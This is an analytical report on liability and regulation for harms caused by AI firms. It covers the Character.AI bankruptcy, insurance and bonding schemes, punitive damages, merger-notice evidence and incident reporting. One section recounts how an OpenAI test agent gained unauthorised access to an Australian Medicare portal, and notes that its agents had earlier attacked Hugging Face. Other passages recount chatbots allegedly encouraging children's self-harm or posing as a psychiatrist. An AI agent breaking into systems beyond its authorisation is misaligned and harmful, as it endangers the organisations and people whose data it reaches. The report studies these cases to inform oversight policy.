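Character.AI, a Californian company whose users talk to chatbots modelled on fictional characters and celebrities, filed for Chapter 11 bankruptcy on 12 October 2026. Chapter 11 allows a company to keep operating under court supervision while it reorganises or sells itself. Three years earlier, investors had valued Character.AI at $1 billion.

Families in several states had sued Character.AI, alleging that its chatbots harmed their children. In the best-known case, Megan Garcia sued Character.AI and Google in 2024 after her 14-year-old son died by suicide (Los Angeles Times, *Disney strikes $20-million deal for Character.ai’s assets*). Google had licensed Character.AI's technology and rehired its founders. In January 2026 the two companies agreed in principle to settle multiple suits. Fortune (2026) found no admission of liability in the court filings, and the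 terms were not disclosed. At the end of July, judges still had to approve the Colorado agreements (MLex, *Character Tech, Google settle Colorado suits over AI chatbots, parties tell court*, 2026).

Other claims were still open when Character.AI filed for bankruptcy. CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* reports that Kentucky had sued over chatbots that allegedly led children to harm themselves, and Pennsylvania over one that allegedly posed as a licensed psychiatrist. The company had reached preliminary settlements with five families and was negotiating with a group of states, according to CNA's *US states seek children's data protections in Character.AI bankruptcy*.

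Character.ai estimated its assets and its liabilities at between $50 million and $100 million each, according to Mint's *AI startup with 12 million users faces bankruptcy*. At an auction in December, a new company called Smirks and Pangs won the app and the rest of the business with a bid that Character.ai valued at over $32 million, including $24.7 million in cash, according to CNA's *Character.ai to sell app and ongoing business for $24.7 million cash*. Disney won a licence to the technology, along with some of Character.ai's legal claims, for $20 million. The sales depended on a court hearing scheduled for 7 and 8 December, and Character.ai expected to complete them at the end of the month, according to its *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026).

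The two bids include $44.7 million in cash, which is less than the lowest estimate of the company's liabilities. If the liabilities were $100 million and the company had nothing else to distribute, its creditors would receive less than 45 cents on the dollar, before bankruptcy costs. They may receive more if the company has other assets, and the families may also receive money from Google. A young company's ability to pay can shrink quickly. Investors valued this one at $1 billion in 2023, and the bids it attracted in 2026 were worth about $52 million.

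Much of a start-up's value lies in its staff and its investors' expectations, which creditors cannot seize. Disney hired most of Character.AI's employees in September, before the bankruptcy. A regulator who had used the company's 2023 valuation to judge whether it could pay for the harm it might cause would have greatly overestimated what victims could later collect.

The company sought to sell its assets "free and clear" of claims to the fullest extent the law allows, according to its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026). These terms let a buyer run the platform without taking on the old claims, and claimants seek payment from the sale proceeds instead. Buyers presumably pay more for a business without lawsuits attached, so the terms may help claimants. They also allow a risky activity to continue after the company that ran it has failed. A lawyer for the states told the court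 that the states did not want past harms to start again under a new owner. The buyer will not receive the accounts of users under 18.

The bankruptcy is much weaker evidence that lawsuits alone can ruin an AI company. Character.AI blamed legal expenses, but also the price of computing power and skilled staff, and it was losing $8 million to $9 million a month. Its total estimated liabilities equalled six months to a year of losses at that rate. According to Koebler (2026), in *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work*, the company's own filings described a business that could not have lasted even without the legal problems.

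The case also does not show that the company took less care because it expected to avoid paying. Evidence for that would have to come from decisions it made years earlier, such as how much it spent on protecting children while it was still growing. Because the settlement terms are secret, outsiders cannot compare the compensation with the company's wealth.

### Compulsory insurance and bonds

As Logue argued, the firms that most need insurance have the least reason to buy it. In Shavell's 1986 model, a firm that considers only average costs never buys insurance against harm greater than its wealth, and a firm that dislikes risk buys it only if its assets exceed a critical level. If courts apply a negligence rule without error, neither kind of firm buys insurance, because taking due care already protects it from liability.

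The effect of compulsory insurance on care depends on whether the insurer can tell how careful the firm is. If it can, it will charge the firm $5 million for $1 billion of cover if the firm has taken the precaution and $10 million if it hasn't, so the firm will spend $1 million on the precaution to save $5 million on the premium. If the insurer can't tell, the premium is the same either way and the firm has no reason to take the precaution. The table shows the resulting chance of an accident under strict liability.

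| | Firm worth $50 million | Firm worth $250 million |
|---|---|---|
| No insurance | 1% | 0.5% |
| Compulsory insurance, insurer can check the precaution | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| Compulsory insurance, insurer cannot check it | 1% | 1% |

If nobody can monitor the firm's precautions, insurance therefore makes the richer firm more dangerous, because the firm no longer risks its own $250 million. Shavell gives the example of a utility worth $200 million that must buy a $1 billion policy. Once insured, it might cut back on safety inspections and staff training. The policy still has one benefit, because a firm facing a $10 million premium will not carry on an activity worth less than that.

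Insurers can check equipment more easily than behaviour. An insurer could confirm that an AI developer had run a particular test before release, but would find it harder to learn whether managers took a worrying result seriously.

A bond leaves more of the firm's own money at stake. Before it starts, the firm hands over a sum or finds a guarantor who promises it, and the firm loses that sum if it leaves damage behind. Because the firm bears the loss, it still has a reason to take precautions that nobody else can see. But raising the money can be difficult. A $1 billion bond would exclude almost every small firm, including one willing to pay the $6 million a year that its activity costs society.

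The same objection applies to a rule that firms must own a minimum amount of assets before they begin. Shavell imagines a chemical plant that could cause several million dollars of damage but whose expected harm is only $100,000. Anyone willing to pay about $100,000 for the right to run the plant should be able to run it, but a requirement to own $2 million would keep some of them out. In *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (2005), Shavell again finds that such requirements can improve decisions about risk but can also shut out parties with few assets.

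### Oil and gas drillers in Texas

Texas provides some of the best evidence on how firms respond when they can no longer avoid payment through bankruptcy. In 2001 the state passed a law requiring oil and gas drillers to buy private insurance for damage beyond what their own assets would cover. *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow* (Boomhower 2019) uses state records to study its effects.

The industry suited the question because its firms vary widely in size. According to UCSD Economics' *Assistant Professor Judd Boomhower on Environmental Damage Regulation*, small firms operate many American wells, and some run only one. Each well can pollute groundwater, so its operator must spend money to prevent leaks. If a leak occurs, a small operator can declare bankruptcy and leave the cleanup to others.

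A large driller would have had to pay for its damage even without the new law, so the insurance requirement should have changed its behaviour less. Boomhower therefore compared how large and small firms responded. According to the American Economic Association, insurers based each driller's premium on its safety record and its ability to cover environmental costs. A small firm with a poor record now had to pay a higher premium every year, before any further accident.

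Small firms' environmental outcomes improved substantially, and these firms produced less oil and gas. Larger firms with better environmental records took over most of the lost production. Some production at expensive wells stopped altogether, and Boomhower thinks that production may have cost society more than it was worth.

As Shavell's theory predicts, firms that could escape liability had taken too little care, and some had carried on activities they would have given up if they had faced the full cost. The fall in production was therefore partly a benefit. But some small operators with safe wells may have left because they could not get affordable insurance.

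The Texas study shows that insurance can strengthen a weak incentive to take care. It is a good reason to expect compulsory insurance to work where accidents are common enough for insurers to judge risk from past records. An insurer can compare thousands of wells with similar equipment and see which operators have leaks. A developer of frontier AI models has few competitors, changes its product several times a year and may never have caused a large accident, so an insurer would have little evidence for pricing the risk.

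Oil & Gas Journal's *When wells go idle* reports that other states set very different bonding requirements for wells, and that these requirements weigh heavily on operators' cash flow. The federal government introduced a bonding rule in 2024, and the Trump administration withdrew it the following year. Firms have a strong reason to lobby against having to put up money in advance, so bonds are also subject to the political pressure that weakens later penalties.

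### Would insurers make AI safer?

Insurance gives a firm less reason to be careful because the insurer will pay, an effect economists call moral hazard. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) examines when insurers' efforts to prevent losses outweigh this effect. An insurer can make the firm pay the first part of every claim, monitor its conduct, require certain safeguards as a condition of coverage, and refuse to pay if the firm breaks the terms. Some insurers have also funded research into safer technology and lobbied for stricter laws.

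Sceptics, however, give examples of insurers setting prices too low to win customers, failing to cooperate with each other, and encouraging policyholders to tick boxes or hide information that might help someone sue them. Logue's hope that competition would keep insurers' prices accurate is only partly justified. An insurer that charges too much quickly loses customers to competitors, but one that charges too little for a rare disaster may grow for years before the disaster happens.

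Trout concludes that insurance is most useful for catastrophic accidents that harm people other than a firm's customers. A company whose product injures its customers loses sales as well as facing lawsuits, so it already has a reason to make the product safer. Someone who isn't a customer, such as a patient whose hospital loses power in an AI-assisted cyberattack, can't pressure the developer by taking their business elsewhere. Trout also lists overconfidence, a race for market share and the cost of safety research among the reasons frontier developers may take too little care, even if they could pay for the harm.

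Trout prefers a law requiring a few major developers to insure against catastrophic risks, which ordinary policies usually exclude. One specialised insurer would cover them all, ideally a mutual, meaning that the developers would own it. Each member would lose money if another caused a disaster, so it would have a reason to insist on good precautions across the industry. Developers could not satisfy the law with a "pure captive", an insurer that one company sets up to cover only itself. Trout also thinks insurance works best if the law makes one party liable without proof of fault, so that everybody knows in advance who needs cover.

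This proposal avoids a price war between insurers by giving up competition. It would also give one private organisation the power to decide which developers could operate, with less public accountability than a government agency. A mutual's members are also competitors, who could set requirements that a new rival could not meet, or agree to be lenient about a risk they all share. Trout works for an AI insurance company, although he states that it did not fund the research.

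But insurers have recently been pulling back from covering AI. In *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, Allen (2026) proposes four government interventions to develop an insurance market that would speed up AI adoption. Allen, who works at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, is mainly concerned about companies that want to use AI but cannot get insurance.

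The insurers' retreat also makes them less able to reduce the risk, because a firm without a policy has no insurer checking its precautions. If insurance were compulsory, the retreat would amount to a ban that no legislature had voted for. A government could bring insurers back by promising to pay the largest claims, but they would then have less reason to look for the faults that cause them. Insurers may lack the data to set a price even for systems that turn out to be safe, so their withdrawal does not prove that AI is too dangerous to insure.

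### Liability for parent companies, lenders and managers

Another remedy is to hold a richer party liable. If a parent company worth $2 billion owns the firm worth $50 million and has to pay for all the harm the firm causes, the $1 million precaution saves the parent $5 million. Courts can sometimes hold a company's owners responsible for its debts, which lawyers call piercing the corporate veil. Shavell writes in his 1986 article that extending liability reduces risk to the extent that the additional parties have assets at stake and can control the firm's actions.

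A parent company usually meets both conditions. A shareholder with a tiny stake has no control over the firm, and making such shareholders liable for its accidents would mainly discourage them from investing. A venture capital fund with a seat on the board falls in between. If parent companies are liable but outside investors are not, a large company has a reason to hire an independent start-up for dangerous work instead of setting up a subsidiary to do it.

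Lenders can require a firm to take precautions as a condition of a loan, and a legislature could give them a reason to do so by letting accident victims collect from the firm before lenders do. However, a lender that might lose its money will charge more interest. The firm then keeps less profit in a year without an accident, so it has less to lose from having one and may become less careful.

Google's part in the Character.AI settlements shows how much a second defendant can matter when the first runs out of money. Google had licensed Character.AI's technology and hired its founders but did not own the company. A trial would have tested how far liability extends, but the settlements left that question undecided. In the oil industry, when the current owner of old wells goes bankrupt, the duty to close them down can return to earlier owners. Lawyers and operators call this "boomerang liability."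 An owner who expects it has a reason to check, before selling, whether a buyer can afford the clean-up.

Criminal law can affect managers even if neither they nor the company can pay. Galle worried about managers who leave before a fine is imposed, but leaving does not protect them from prison. Shavell notes that imprisonment is expensive for society, which limits its use. Prosecutors would also have to prove what a particular person knew or did, often in a project with hundreds of people.

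### Punitive damages after a smaller accident

Gabriel Weil would let courts use an accident that a firm can pay for to charge it for the risk of a disaster that it couldn't. An AI agent might break into one company's server and do $1 million of damage because of a fault that could also have led it to shut down a power grid. Under the usual rule, the developer would pay $1 million. Weil would let the court add punitive damages, a sum beyond compensation, to reflect the risk of the grid shutdown, which the developer could never have paid for. This differs from raising damages to make up for accidents that nobody traces to the firm responsible.

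Suppose the fault causes a small accident 25 times as often as it causes the $1 billion disaster, so that the chances are 25 percent and 1 percent without the precaution, and half as much with it. If the disaster happened, victims could collect $50 million and would lose the other $950 million. The court therefore divides $950 million by 25 and adds $38 million to the $1 million award. The precaution now saves the firm 12.5 percent of $39 million through fewer small accidents and $250,000 through the lower risk of disaster. The total is about $5.1 million, which is also what the precaution saves society if the small accidents are included. (The calculation ignores the possibility that both accidents happen.)

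The method can improve care even if the firm cannot pay the correct award. If small accidents were only ten times as common as the disaster, the court would have to add $95 million to the award for a small accident, which is more than the firm owns. The prospect of losing its entire $50 million after one small accident would still make the precaution worthwhile for the firm. But if small accidents were less than three times as common as the disaster, even taking everything the firm had would not be enough. The method does not work for disasters that come without warning.

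The greatest difficulty is estimating the risk. If the disaster were 250 times less common than the small accident, the right addition would be $3.8 million instead of $38 million. A jury would have to choose between such figures with no past disaster to guide it, relying on each side's paid experts. Weil's proposal therefore loses one advantage of strict liability, that the court needs to know only the size of a loss that has already occurred.

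American constitutional law is another obstacle, because the Supreme Court held in 2003 that few punitive awards larger than a single-digit multiple of compensation would be valid. The multiple in the example is 38. A legislature could avoid part of the problem by charging the same sum as a fine or a tax, but then officials, rather than a jury, would have to estimate the risk.

A firm might also respond to the award by preventing the small accident and leaving the larger danger in place. For example, developers could block the kind of break-in that victims notice without correcting the underlying fault, which would remove both the warning and the penalty. Secret settlements would weaken the incentive less, because a victim who could win $39 million at trial would demand close to that amount. But they would still keep regulators and other developers from learning about the fault.

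### Harm that nobody can pay for

Compulsory insurance doesn't solve this problem when the harm is also larger than the insurer can pay, because the insurer is then judgment-proof too. Suppose an AI system has a 1 percent chance of causing $1 trillion of harm, a precaution would halve that chance, and the developer's insurer can pay at most $10 billion. The precaution would save society $5 billion on average but would save the insurer only $50 million. The insurer would lower its premium by at most $50 million, so the developer would refuse a precaution costing $100 million, even though it would save society fifty times its cost.

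Governments can still compensate people after a disaster of this size. Some American states have funds that pay the victims of uninsured drivers, and Shavell suggests either a publicly financed fund or compulsory insurance for potential victims. These arrangements spread the loss but do little to prevent it. They can also weaken prevention through what Trout calls "charity hazard", where a developer that expects the government to step in has less reason to take precautions.

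If a catastrophe killed most people or destroyed the courts, no one would pay damages. In the formula for the actor's costs, *q* would be zero, and the actor's wealth would no longer matter. The risk to their own lives would give the developer's managers a real incentive to be careful, but each would weigh only one life or one family against the project's profits, while the loss would fall on everybody. Trout's concern about overconfident founders also applies, since people who think the danger is tiny will not spend much to avoid it.

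Only controls that take effect before the disaster can influence such a risk. They include safety standards, taxes on risky activity, punitive damages for smaller accidents, and prior approval. All of them require an estimate of the danger, and prior approval requires an especially good one. Under the reviewer's rule, a project that would bring $10 billion of benefit if it went well and do $1 trillion of harm if it went badly should go ahead only if the chance of disaster is below about 1 percent. For a harm of $100 trillion, the limit is about 0.01 percent. A reviewer whose test could not distinguish 0.01 percent from 0.1 percent would have little reason to approve such a project.

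This is an argument for stopping some activities, but it is only as strong as the evidence that the disaster is possible. If no evidence were needed, anybody could block a useful project by imagining a large enough loss. A reviewer can test the claim by asking for a plausible way the disaster could happen and checking whether the system can carry out the necessary steps.

### Evidence that insurance could replace approval

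Insurance could replace prior approval for a particular risk if insurers' checks and refusals prevented about as much harm as a reviewer would, at a lower cost. The Texas study suggests that a state could test this by requiring some developers to buy insurance before others and comparing how many incidents each group had. Someone other than the developers would need to report the incidents, since a company whose premium rises after an incident has a reason not to report it.

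If two developers with very different safety practices paid the same premium for the same cover, the insurer probably could not tell how careful each one was, and compulsory insurance might make matters worse. The policy's limits matter as much as its price, because a policy that paid no more than $100 million and excluded cyberattacks would give the insurer no reason to prevent a $1 billion cyberattack.

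Loss records for rare disasters build up too slowly to be useful. Researchers could instead plant known faults in test systems and see whether insurers' inspectors find them before the insurers agree to provide cover. They could give official reviewers the same systems and compare the results. They would also need to observe what insurers do after finding a serious fault, because an insurer liable for only $10 billion of a $1 trillion loss might still sell the policy.

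## When harm goes unnoticed or cannot be traced

A firm with plenty of money may still take too little care if *q*, its chance of being held liable, is low. If victims notice half of all accidents, trace half of those they notice, and win 80 percent of the cases that follow, *q* is 20 percent.

Delay makes it harder to trace harm and to hold anyone liable for it. A solvent might cause kidney disease 20 years after workers breathe it. By then the employer may have thrown away its records, the workers may have handled other chemicals in other jobs, and the legal deadline for suing may have passed.

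When harm has several possible causes, a claim can fail even if the statistics are clear. Suppose a disease normally affects 100 people in a town, and pollution from a factory raises the number to 130. The chance that the factory caused any particular patient's illness is 30 in 130, or 23 percent. A court that asks whether the factory was more likely than not the cause will reject all 130 claims. If the pollution had raised the number to 250, every patient would win, and the factory would pay for 100 illnesses it did not cause. With good enough statistics, a court could avoid both errors by awarding each patient a share of the loss equal to the probability that the factory caused the illness.

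Small losses spread over many people are a separate problem. A company that overcharges a million customers by $10 each takes $10 million, but no customer will hire a lawyer over $10. A class action, in which one lawyer sues for everyone, can solve this once somebody notices the overcharge. Companies can also lower *q* deliberately, by destroying records or paying victims to keep quiet.

### Multiplying the damages

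The standard remedy in economics is to divide the harm by *q*, the probability of liability, when setting damages, so that the firms held liable also pay for those that escape. If a harm of $10 million leads to liability only 20 percent of the time, the court should award $50 million. Schmitz's objection to joint use relied on this remedy.

The firm needs $50 million to pay such an award. If it has only $30 million, its expected payment is 20 percent of that, or $6 million, and it takes only as much care as it would if the harm were $6 million. The table shows the expected payment for firms of different sizes.

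| Firm's assets | Ordinary damages ($10 million) | Multiplied damages ($50 million) |
|---|---|---|
| $5 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| $10 million | $2 million | $2 million |
| $30 million | $2 million | $6 million |
| $50 million or more | $2 million | $10 million |

The firm with $30 million cannot pay the multiplied award, but a regulator might not think of it as judgment-proof because it could pay for the harm three times over. The shortfall grows as detection gets worse. If *q* were 1 percent, a firm would need $1 billion to face the full cost of a $10 million accident. Multiplying the award makes no difference for a firm whose assets are no greater than the harm.

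Courts would also have to choose the multiple. American antitrust law lets private plaintiffs recover three times their losses, which would be right if one violation in three led to a judgment. A fixed multiple is too high for conspicuous harms, such as an oil tanker running aground, and too low for hidden ones, such as an underground pipe leaking for years.

Multiplied damages also make concealment more attractive. Suppose a firm can cut *q* from 20 to 10 percent by spending $3 million on hiding what it has done. Under ordinary damages this saves the firm $1 million on average, which is less than it spends. Under multiplied damages it saves $5 million. The court can add a penalty for concealment, but a larger award will not deter a firm that cannot pay the original one.

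### Mergers without advance notice

A change in American merger law shows what can happen when an authority can still act but is no longer notified. Before 1976, rival companies often merged quietly and hoped to combine their operations before the government found out. *New Paper Reveals "Stealth" Consolidation But Competitive Effects Remain Hidden* (Stapp, 2019) cites El Paso Natural Gas, which bought its only potential rival in one market. The government's challenge took 17 years and went to the Supreme Court seven times.

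The Hart-Scott-Rodino Act of 1976 requires companies to notify the antitrust agencies before a large merger and then wait 10 to 30 days. After the wait, they may merge without permission unless the agencies intervene. In 2000 Congress raised the size threshold for notification from about $10–15 million to $50 million, starting in 2001. Smaller anticompetitive mergers remained illegal, and the agencies could still challenge them.

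The economist Thomas Wollmann used this change as a natural experiment in *Stealth Consolidation* (2019). He compared newly exempt mergers with larger ones that still required notice. Within each group, he compared mergers between companies in the same industry with other mergers, because antitrust agencies are more likely to challenge mergers between competitors. A booming economy would have increased large mergers as well, and savings on paperwork would have encouraged small mergers of every kind. If only small mergers between competitors increased, reduced scrutiny is the more likely explanation.

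Notifications fell by 70 percent, and investigations of newly exempt mergers fell by about 90 percent, to almost zero. Newly exempt mergers between competitors rose sharply, while other newly exempt mergers did not. Wollmann's *Online Appendix to “Stealth Consolidation”* (2018) estimates the increase at 324 mergers a year. The estimates hardly changed when he left out software companies or mergers worth more than $150 million.

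The agencies had been blocking only about 13 mergers a year in the whole economy, although they forced changes to others. Most of the effect therefore came from mergers that companies would not previously have attempted. Economists want liability to provide this kind of deterrence, and here it depended heavily on companies expecting the agencies to know about a merger.

Stapp accepts the increase in mergers but denies that Wollmann showed any harm from them. Companies in the data are grouped by broad industry codes, so a hospital in Ohio and one in Texas count as competitors though no patient would choose between them. Some of the extra mergers may also have been harmless but previously avoided because companies feared a mistaken challenge. Wollmann wrote that his results did not show which policy was better, because he had not compared the harm with the savings from fewer reports.

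His later work on kidney dialysis answers much of this objection for one industry. Dialysis patients need several treatments a week, so they use nearby clinics, and Medicare, the American public health insurance programme, sets most prices. Clinics therefore compete mainly on quality. In *How to Get Away with Merger*, Wollmann studied about 4,000 changes in clinic ownership between 1996 and 2017. Companies had to report about half of them. When a reported purchase would have left a local market highly concentrated, the regulator made the buyer sell clinics in nearly 90 percent of cases. When a purchase was exempt from reporting, the regulator almost never did so, even if the purchase created a local monopoly.

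Patients did worse after exempt purchases that greatly reduced competition. Survival rates fell by 2 percentage points from 86 percent, and hospitalisation rates rose by 4 points from 64 percent. Wollmann estimates that requiring notice of every purchase would have produced $2.1 billion of benefits and cost the agencies $10 million. The benefits depend on how he values a year of life, and the $10 million leaves out what companies would spend on filing reports. Even if companies spent a hundred times as much as the agencies, the benefits would be about twice the total cost.

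The 2001 change removed both the notice and the waiting period, so the experiment cannot show how much each contributed. The agencies may not have heard about a merger, or may have heard too late to separate the companies cheaply. Companies' behaviour suggests that whether the agencies knew about a merger mattered a great deal. Wollmann's *Strategic announcements of nonreportable mergers* describes how antitrust lawyers warned clients that public announcements could draw the agencies' attention to exempt mergers. After the change, the number of mergers with secret prices rose by nearly 50 percent relative to mergers with published prices. Companies would have had less reason to hide these details if they thought the agencies could do nothing after a merger.

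Wollmann got around some of this secrecy by using the total cash that public companies must report spending on acquisitions each year. If a company spent $40 million and made only one purchase, at an undisclosed price, that purchase probably cost $40 million. Records kept for another reason can thus reveal something a company has not announced, although here they did so years later and to a researcher.

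### Tracing what an AI agent did

When an AI agent causes harm, the victim may notice at once but be unable to tell who is responsible. Suppose a wholesaler uses an agent to collect debts, and the agent takes $80,000 from a stranger's bank account. One company developed the model, and another provides the payment tool. The model may have misread its instructions, the wholesaler may have given it the wrong account number, or the payment tool may have charged the wrong account.

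If the three explanations are equally likely, the stranger cannot show that any one company was probably at fault. All three could then escape liability for negligence, although one of them almost certainly caused the loss. The law could make the wholesaler liable for whatever its agent does. Without such a rule, each company has a reason to blame the others and withhold its own evidence.

Tran describes proposals to shift the burden of proof, so that a court would presume the AI system was defective unless the developer or the business using it proved otherwise. This would help the stranger and give companies a reason to keep good records, because a company without them would lose. However, the developer may be in another country, which adds disputes over where to sue and whose law applies. Tran gives the example of an Australian mayor who considered but did not pursue a lawsuit over ChatGPT's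 false claim that he had been involved in bribery.

Detailed records of an agent's actions would help more directly. Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, propose "decision–action lineage", a record that links the data an agent used to its decision, its action and the effect. It also has an entry each time one agent hands work to another. In the debt example, this record would contain the account number the wholesaler supplied, the one the agent sent to the payment tool, and the one the tool charged. The company responsible is the one at the step where the number changed.

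A company could alter its own records, so it is safer if several companies keep them. The wholesaler's record of a request to the payment tool should match the tool provider's copy. Records are less useful for judging whether a company was careful enough. If the number changed inside the model, the log would show that the error came from the model but not whether better training would have prevented it, which a court would need to know to judge negligence.

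### The Medicare portal

The most detailed public case of late discovery involves an agent that OpenAI used in an internal test in June 2026. While researching public spending on medicine, the agent gained unauthorised access to a website that publishes statistics about Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and opened non-public files. According to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*, OpenAI said the information included aggregate health statistics and internal file names, and that it had found no evidence of access to patient records.

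The table gives the dates in Australian time. Most come from emails and messages that the government released in November, which Information Age describes in *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*.

| Event | Date (2026) | Days since access |
|---|---|---|
| The agent opens non-public files | 19 June | 0 |
| OpenAI has recorded the incident internally | By 12 August | 54 |
| OpenAI emails Services Australia, which runs Medicare | 10 September | 83 |
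| Services Australia confirms the vulnerability and takes the portal offline | 15 September | 88 |
| The Prime Minister's office learns of the incident | 19 September | 92 |
| The government tells the public | 24 September | 97 |

The breach could be traced once somebody looked, because OpenAI's own records identified its agent, but until then nobody had noticed it. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, agreed at a parliamentary hearing that Services Australia might never have discovered the breach without the company's email, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. The Prime Minister, Anthony Albanese, said the government's investigation would examine why its own systems had missed it (Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal*, 2026).

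OpenAI found the June breach because it was searching old records. In July its agents had attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, and the company then began reviewing billions of test and training runs. In October it said that the review involved about 50 petabytes of data and cost more than $500,000 a day. By then it had told more than 100 organisations worldwide about security incidents involving its agents. Keeping a log is not enough, because someone also has to search it. The evidence of the June breach existed for weeks before anyone examined it, and a smaller developer might not be able to afford such a search.

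OpenAI then took another 29 days to tell the Australian government. It attributed the delay to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. Kwon later told the hearing that the company had learned to inform people even when it had only partial information.

OpenAI also sent the message to the wrong place, a public inbox for reports of security flaws. Services Australia's staff checked the inbox once a day and saw the email almost 36 hours later. They needed four more days to confirm the problem, which they rated as low in impact. The agency has a poor record with its own incidents. IDM's *Services Australia Privacy Controls Need Work* reports that auditors found it processed only 27 percent of confirmed data breaches within the required time between July 2019 and June 2025.

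Liability played little part in this case. The government called the effects minor, so there was little loss to sue over, as in the visa case. According to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*, the agent broke no current law, and the federal police had not opened an investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime. A court could in theory award a large multiple of a small loss because victims rarely notice such breaches, but OpenAI had reported this one itself, and multiplying its damages would have punished it for doing so.

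### What reporting can repair

Reporting can make up for both poor detection and limited wealth. Suppose the firm with $30 million monitors its own activity, while victims on their own still discover and successfully sue over 20 percent of accidents. The firm finds half of the accidents that victims miss and reports them all. If every report leads to payment, *q* rises from 20 to 60 percent, and the right award for a harm of $10 million falls from $50 million to about $16.7 million, which the firm can pay. Finding and reporting one in six of the accidents that victims miss would be enough, because *q* would then be a third and the award $30 million.

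The firm has to be willing to report, however. If it stays silent, it has a 20 percent chance of losing its $30 million, an expected loss of $6 million. If reporting means paying $10 million for certain, it will stay silent. A threat of higher damages has no effect, because the firm already stands to lose everything it has. A legislature could reduce the payment for firms that report promptly to slightly below $6 million. The firm would then have about the same reason to prevent accidents as before, but victims would find out about the accidents it discovered, and other companies could learn from those accidents. Criminal penalties for managers who conceal an incident would also give the firm a reason to report, without a discount.

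Australia is considering both mandatory reporting and criminal liability for harm by AI systems. On 10 November the government accepted all 18 recommendations of a review of the Medicare incident, including that it "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting", according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026). EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) notes that the recommendations do not themselves create a duty to report or set a starting date. According to HeadTopics, companies that report on time are expected to receive some protection from penalties, and officials will consider making it a crime to fail to prevent harm by AI systems. OpenAI and Anthropic both told the parliamentary inquiry that they would welcome mandatory reporting.

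A three-day deadline starting when the company discovered the incident would have moved the email from day 83 to about day 57, but the company would still have gone 54 days without knowing what its agent had done. A duty that applies only to known incidents could even discourage companies from searching for them, just as a company may prefer not to investigate its own product. To shorten the delay before discovery, the law would need a safety standard that required regular checks of the logs.

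Someone also has to act on the reports. Specialist staff at the American merger agencies receive each notice during a waiting period, whereas at Services Australia reports went to an inbox. A single national office could receive AI incident reports and warn the organisations affected, but it would need enough staff to separate serious reports from trivial ones, because companies that feared penalties for reporting too little might report everything.

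Merger notice also differs from an incident report because it arrives before the act. Companies know that they are about to merge, but OpenAI did not know that its agent would enter the Medicare portal, so it could have given notice only of the test. The agent lacked some of the safeguards of OpenAI's public models, and a rule could require developers to register tests of such agents before giving them access to the internet. The rule could also require each agent to identify its developer to the websites it visits. Services Australia could then have connected unusual activity on its portal to OpenAI, if its staff had been watching for it.

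Like withdrawal, a report made afterwards helps only while there is still harm to prevent. The email led Services Australia to take the vulnerable portal offline before anyone did worse damage through it. But if the agent had published patients' medical records, an email sent the same morning could not have made them private again.

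## What delay and wrong refusals cost: evidence from medicines and medical devices

Requiring approval in advance can prevent harm that would otherwise be discovered too late, but people must do without a useful product while reviewers consider it. They may never get it if the reviewers reject it, or if the cost of testing discourages companies from developing it. Economists have studied these losses longest for medicines. American companies have had to show the government evidence of a new drug's safety since 1938.

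### The 1962 drug amendments

Under the 1938 law, a company sent the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) evidence that its drug was safe, and could start selling it if the agency did not refuse within 180 days. The company did not have to show that the drug worked. In 1959 Senator Estes Kefauver began hearings on complaints that companies were making exaggerated claims to sell minor variations on old drugs at high prices.

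Congress might not have passed the 1962 drug amendments without thalidomide, a sedative that European doctors gave to pregnant women and that caused severe birth defects in thousands of children. The FDA had kept it off the American market under the existing law, although some American doctors had received it for experimental use. The amendments required companies to prove that a drug was effective as well as safe, removed the FDA's time limit, and let the agency change or stop trials on people.

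Sam Peltzman, an economist at the University of California, Los Angeles, tried to work out whether patients had gained from the amendments in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (1973). He first counted new chemical entities, which are drugs containing a single compound that nobody has sold before. Companies introduced an average of 41.5 a year from 1951 to 1962 and 16.1 a year from 1963 to 1970. To check for other causes of the fall, he used data from before the amendments to estimate how the number of new drugs depended on the size of the market and the number of drugs already available. The estimate implied that, without the amendments, companies would have continued to introduce about 41 a year.

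He then used prices and sales to estimate what the missing drugs would have been worth. Before the amendments, a new drug cost about 1.2 times as much as older drugs of the same type. The way sales fell as prices rose suggests that nobody would have bought it at about 1.87 times the older price. Buyers' gains on each prescription therefore ranged from nothing to 0.67 times the older price, and averaged about a third of that price. Economists call this gain consumer surplus.

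The surplus from all the drugs introduced in one year was $51.9 million annually before the amendments and $9.9 million afterwards, because new drugs won a smaller share of the market and buyers valued them less. Patients lost the $42 million difference every year the drugs would have been in use. At an interest rate of 10 percent, this equaled a one-time loss of $420 million, and the loss recurred with each new year's drugs.

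The amendments could still have been worthwhile if they had stopped patients from wasting enough money on useless drugs. Peltzman reasoned that buyers misled by companies would give up a disappointing drug after trying it, so drugs introduced before 1962 should have lost customers faster than those that had passed the new tests. But the older drugs had 8.3 percent of their markets one year after introduction and the same share three years later. He concluded that the amendments had prevented little waste and cost patients $330 million to $400 million a year overall, about the same as a 5 to 10 percent tax on prescriptions.

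Peltzman also checked the drugs against reviews by the American Medical Association. By a deliberately harsh count, 16 of the 80 drugs from 1960–62 were of doubtful value or no better than a cheaper alternative, compared with 9 of the 94 from 1964–70. The money wasted on such drugs fell, but only roughly in proportion to the total value of new drugs. He thought that an arbitrary quota on new drugs would have had much the same effect. If so, the stricter approval threshold blocked good drugs about as often as bad ones.

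### Doubts about Peltzman's estimate

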